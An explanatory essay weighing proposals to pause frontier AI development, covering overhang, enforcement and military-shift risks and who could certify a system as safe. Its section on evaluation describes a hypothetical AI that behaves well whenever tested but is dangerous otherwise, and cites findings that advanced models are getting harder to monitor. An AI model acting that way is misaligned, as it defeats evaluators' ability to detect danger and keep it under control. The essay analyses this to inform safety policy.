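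Christiano wants companies to stop improving their best algorithms now, and the AI Futures Project wants them to pause AI research while governments negotiate. The pause would start in the country that is ahead, and the aim is to turn it into an international slowdown before that country loses its lead.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and wants the world to have its benefits. But he also has a plan for international coordination, so he and the AI Futures Project disagree more about how much to slow down than about how to use the extra time.

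### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom favors a short pause in many scenarios but warns that a badly designed one could leave the world in more danger. Development might move to less careful companies or countries. Advocates of a pause can answer that it could be ended if others refuse to join, which is why the AI Futures Project plans for failed negotiations. In his second pacing essay, Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back, including restrictions on chips, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. This argument works for a pause of months but weakens as the pause uses up the advantage.

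A moratorium might also exempt national security, and work would then move from companies to the military. The public would know less about it, and the developers might care more about weapons than about alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide ban that would apply to governments too, to prevent this. But governments would be policing their own secret programs, and each would suspect the others.

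Another danger is an *overhang*. If companies stop training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, progress may jump when the pause ends. Suppose these improvements together triple the effective computing power available each year. After a two-year pause, developers could immediately train a model with nine times as much, and society would have no experience with the models in between. After a four-month pause, the jump would be only about 1.4 times.

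Yudkowsky and Soares would limit the overhang by also restricting computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Restricting research makes it harder to answer a further objection, that enforcing a pause could require an oppressive state. Inspectors can find large data centers without watching ordinary people, but a few people can do much of the research into algorithms with a whiteboard and a modest number of chips.

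Leaving algorithm research unrestricted also causes problems, because inspectors would have to look for much smaller facilities as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. A long ban has to restrict research or accept increasingly intrusive inspections, while a short pause can mostly avoid both.

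Countries might also cheat on an international ban, or go to war over suspicions that others were cheating. Supporters of a treaty want inspections to reduce those suspicions. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want an international effort to develop the means of slowing down. But developing them takes time, and forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 think little time is left.

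These dangers mostly grow with the length of the pause, which favors a short pause by the leading developer over a long ban. Someone who expects a 5 percent risk and rapid safety progress can reasonably settle for the short pause, but a few months of safety work wouldn't be enough for anyone who thinks disaster is nearly certain.

### Who could certify that a system is safe

If a pause is meant to last until AI is safe, someone has to decide when it is safe. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models are getting harder to monitor. A company that took Altman and Brockman's condition seriously might have to stop sooner than it expected.

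Evaluators can learn a lot from tests when a dangerous system behaves dangerously during them. If a fault shows up in 1 percent of tests, about 300 tests give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it shows up in 0.1 percent, evaluators need about 3,000 tests for the same chance.

Testing can't rule out danger if a system hides its faults. Suppose evaluators think there is an 80 percent chance that a system is safe, a 15 percent chance that it is dangerous and will fail a test, and a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous but behaves well whenever someone is testing it. If it passes every test, they can rule out the second possibility. The chance that it is dangerous is then 5 out of 85, or about 6 percent. More tests of the same kind won't reduce that figure, so a developer that accepts at most a 3 percent risk could never launch based on such tests alone.

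The evaluators would need another kind of evidence to get below 6 percent, such as a reliable way to read a system's intentions from its internal activity, or training methods they had good reason to trust. Researchers are working on both, but neither can yet support a precise estimate of the risk from a superintelligence.

Evaluators also need independence. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its promises, including a promise to slow down, even if they couldn't measure the risk of a launch. Under the White House accord, six companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, which is a reason to let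 a regulator choose.

Amodei wants a law that goes further and blocks the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lawmakers would have to decide which improvements count as corresponding, and what happens when evaluators can't tell. The law won't stop a system that hides its faults if a company may proceed unless evaluators find one. If the company must first convince them that the system is safe, it may have to wait for years while rivals the law doesn't cover gain on it.
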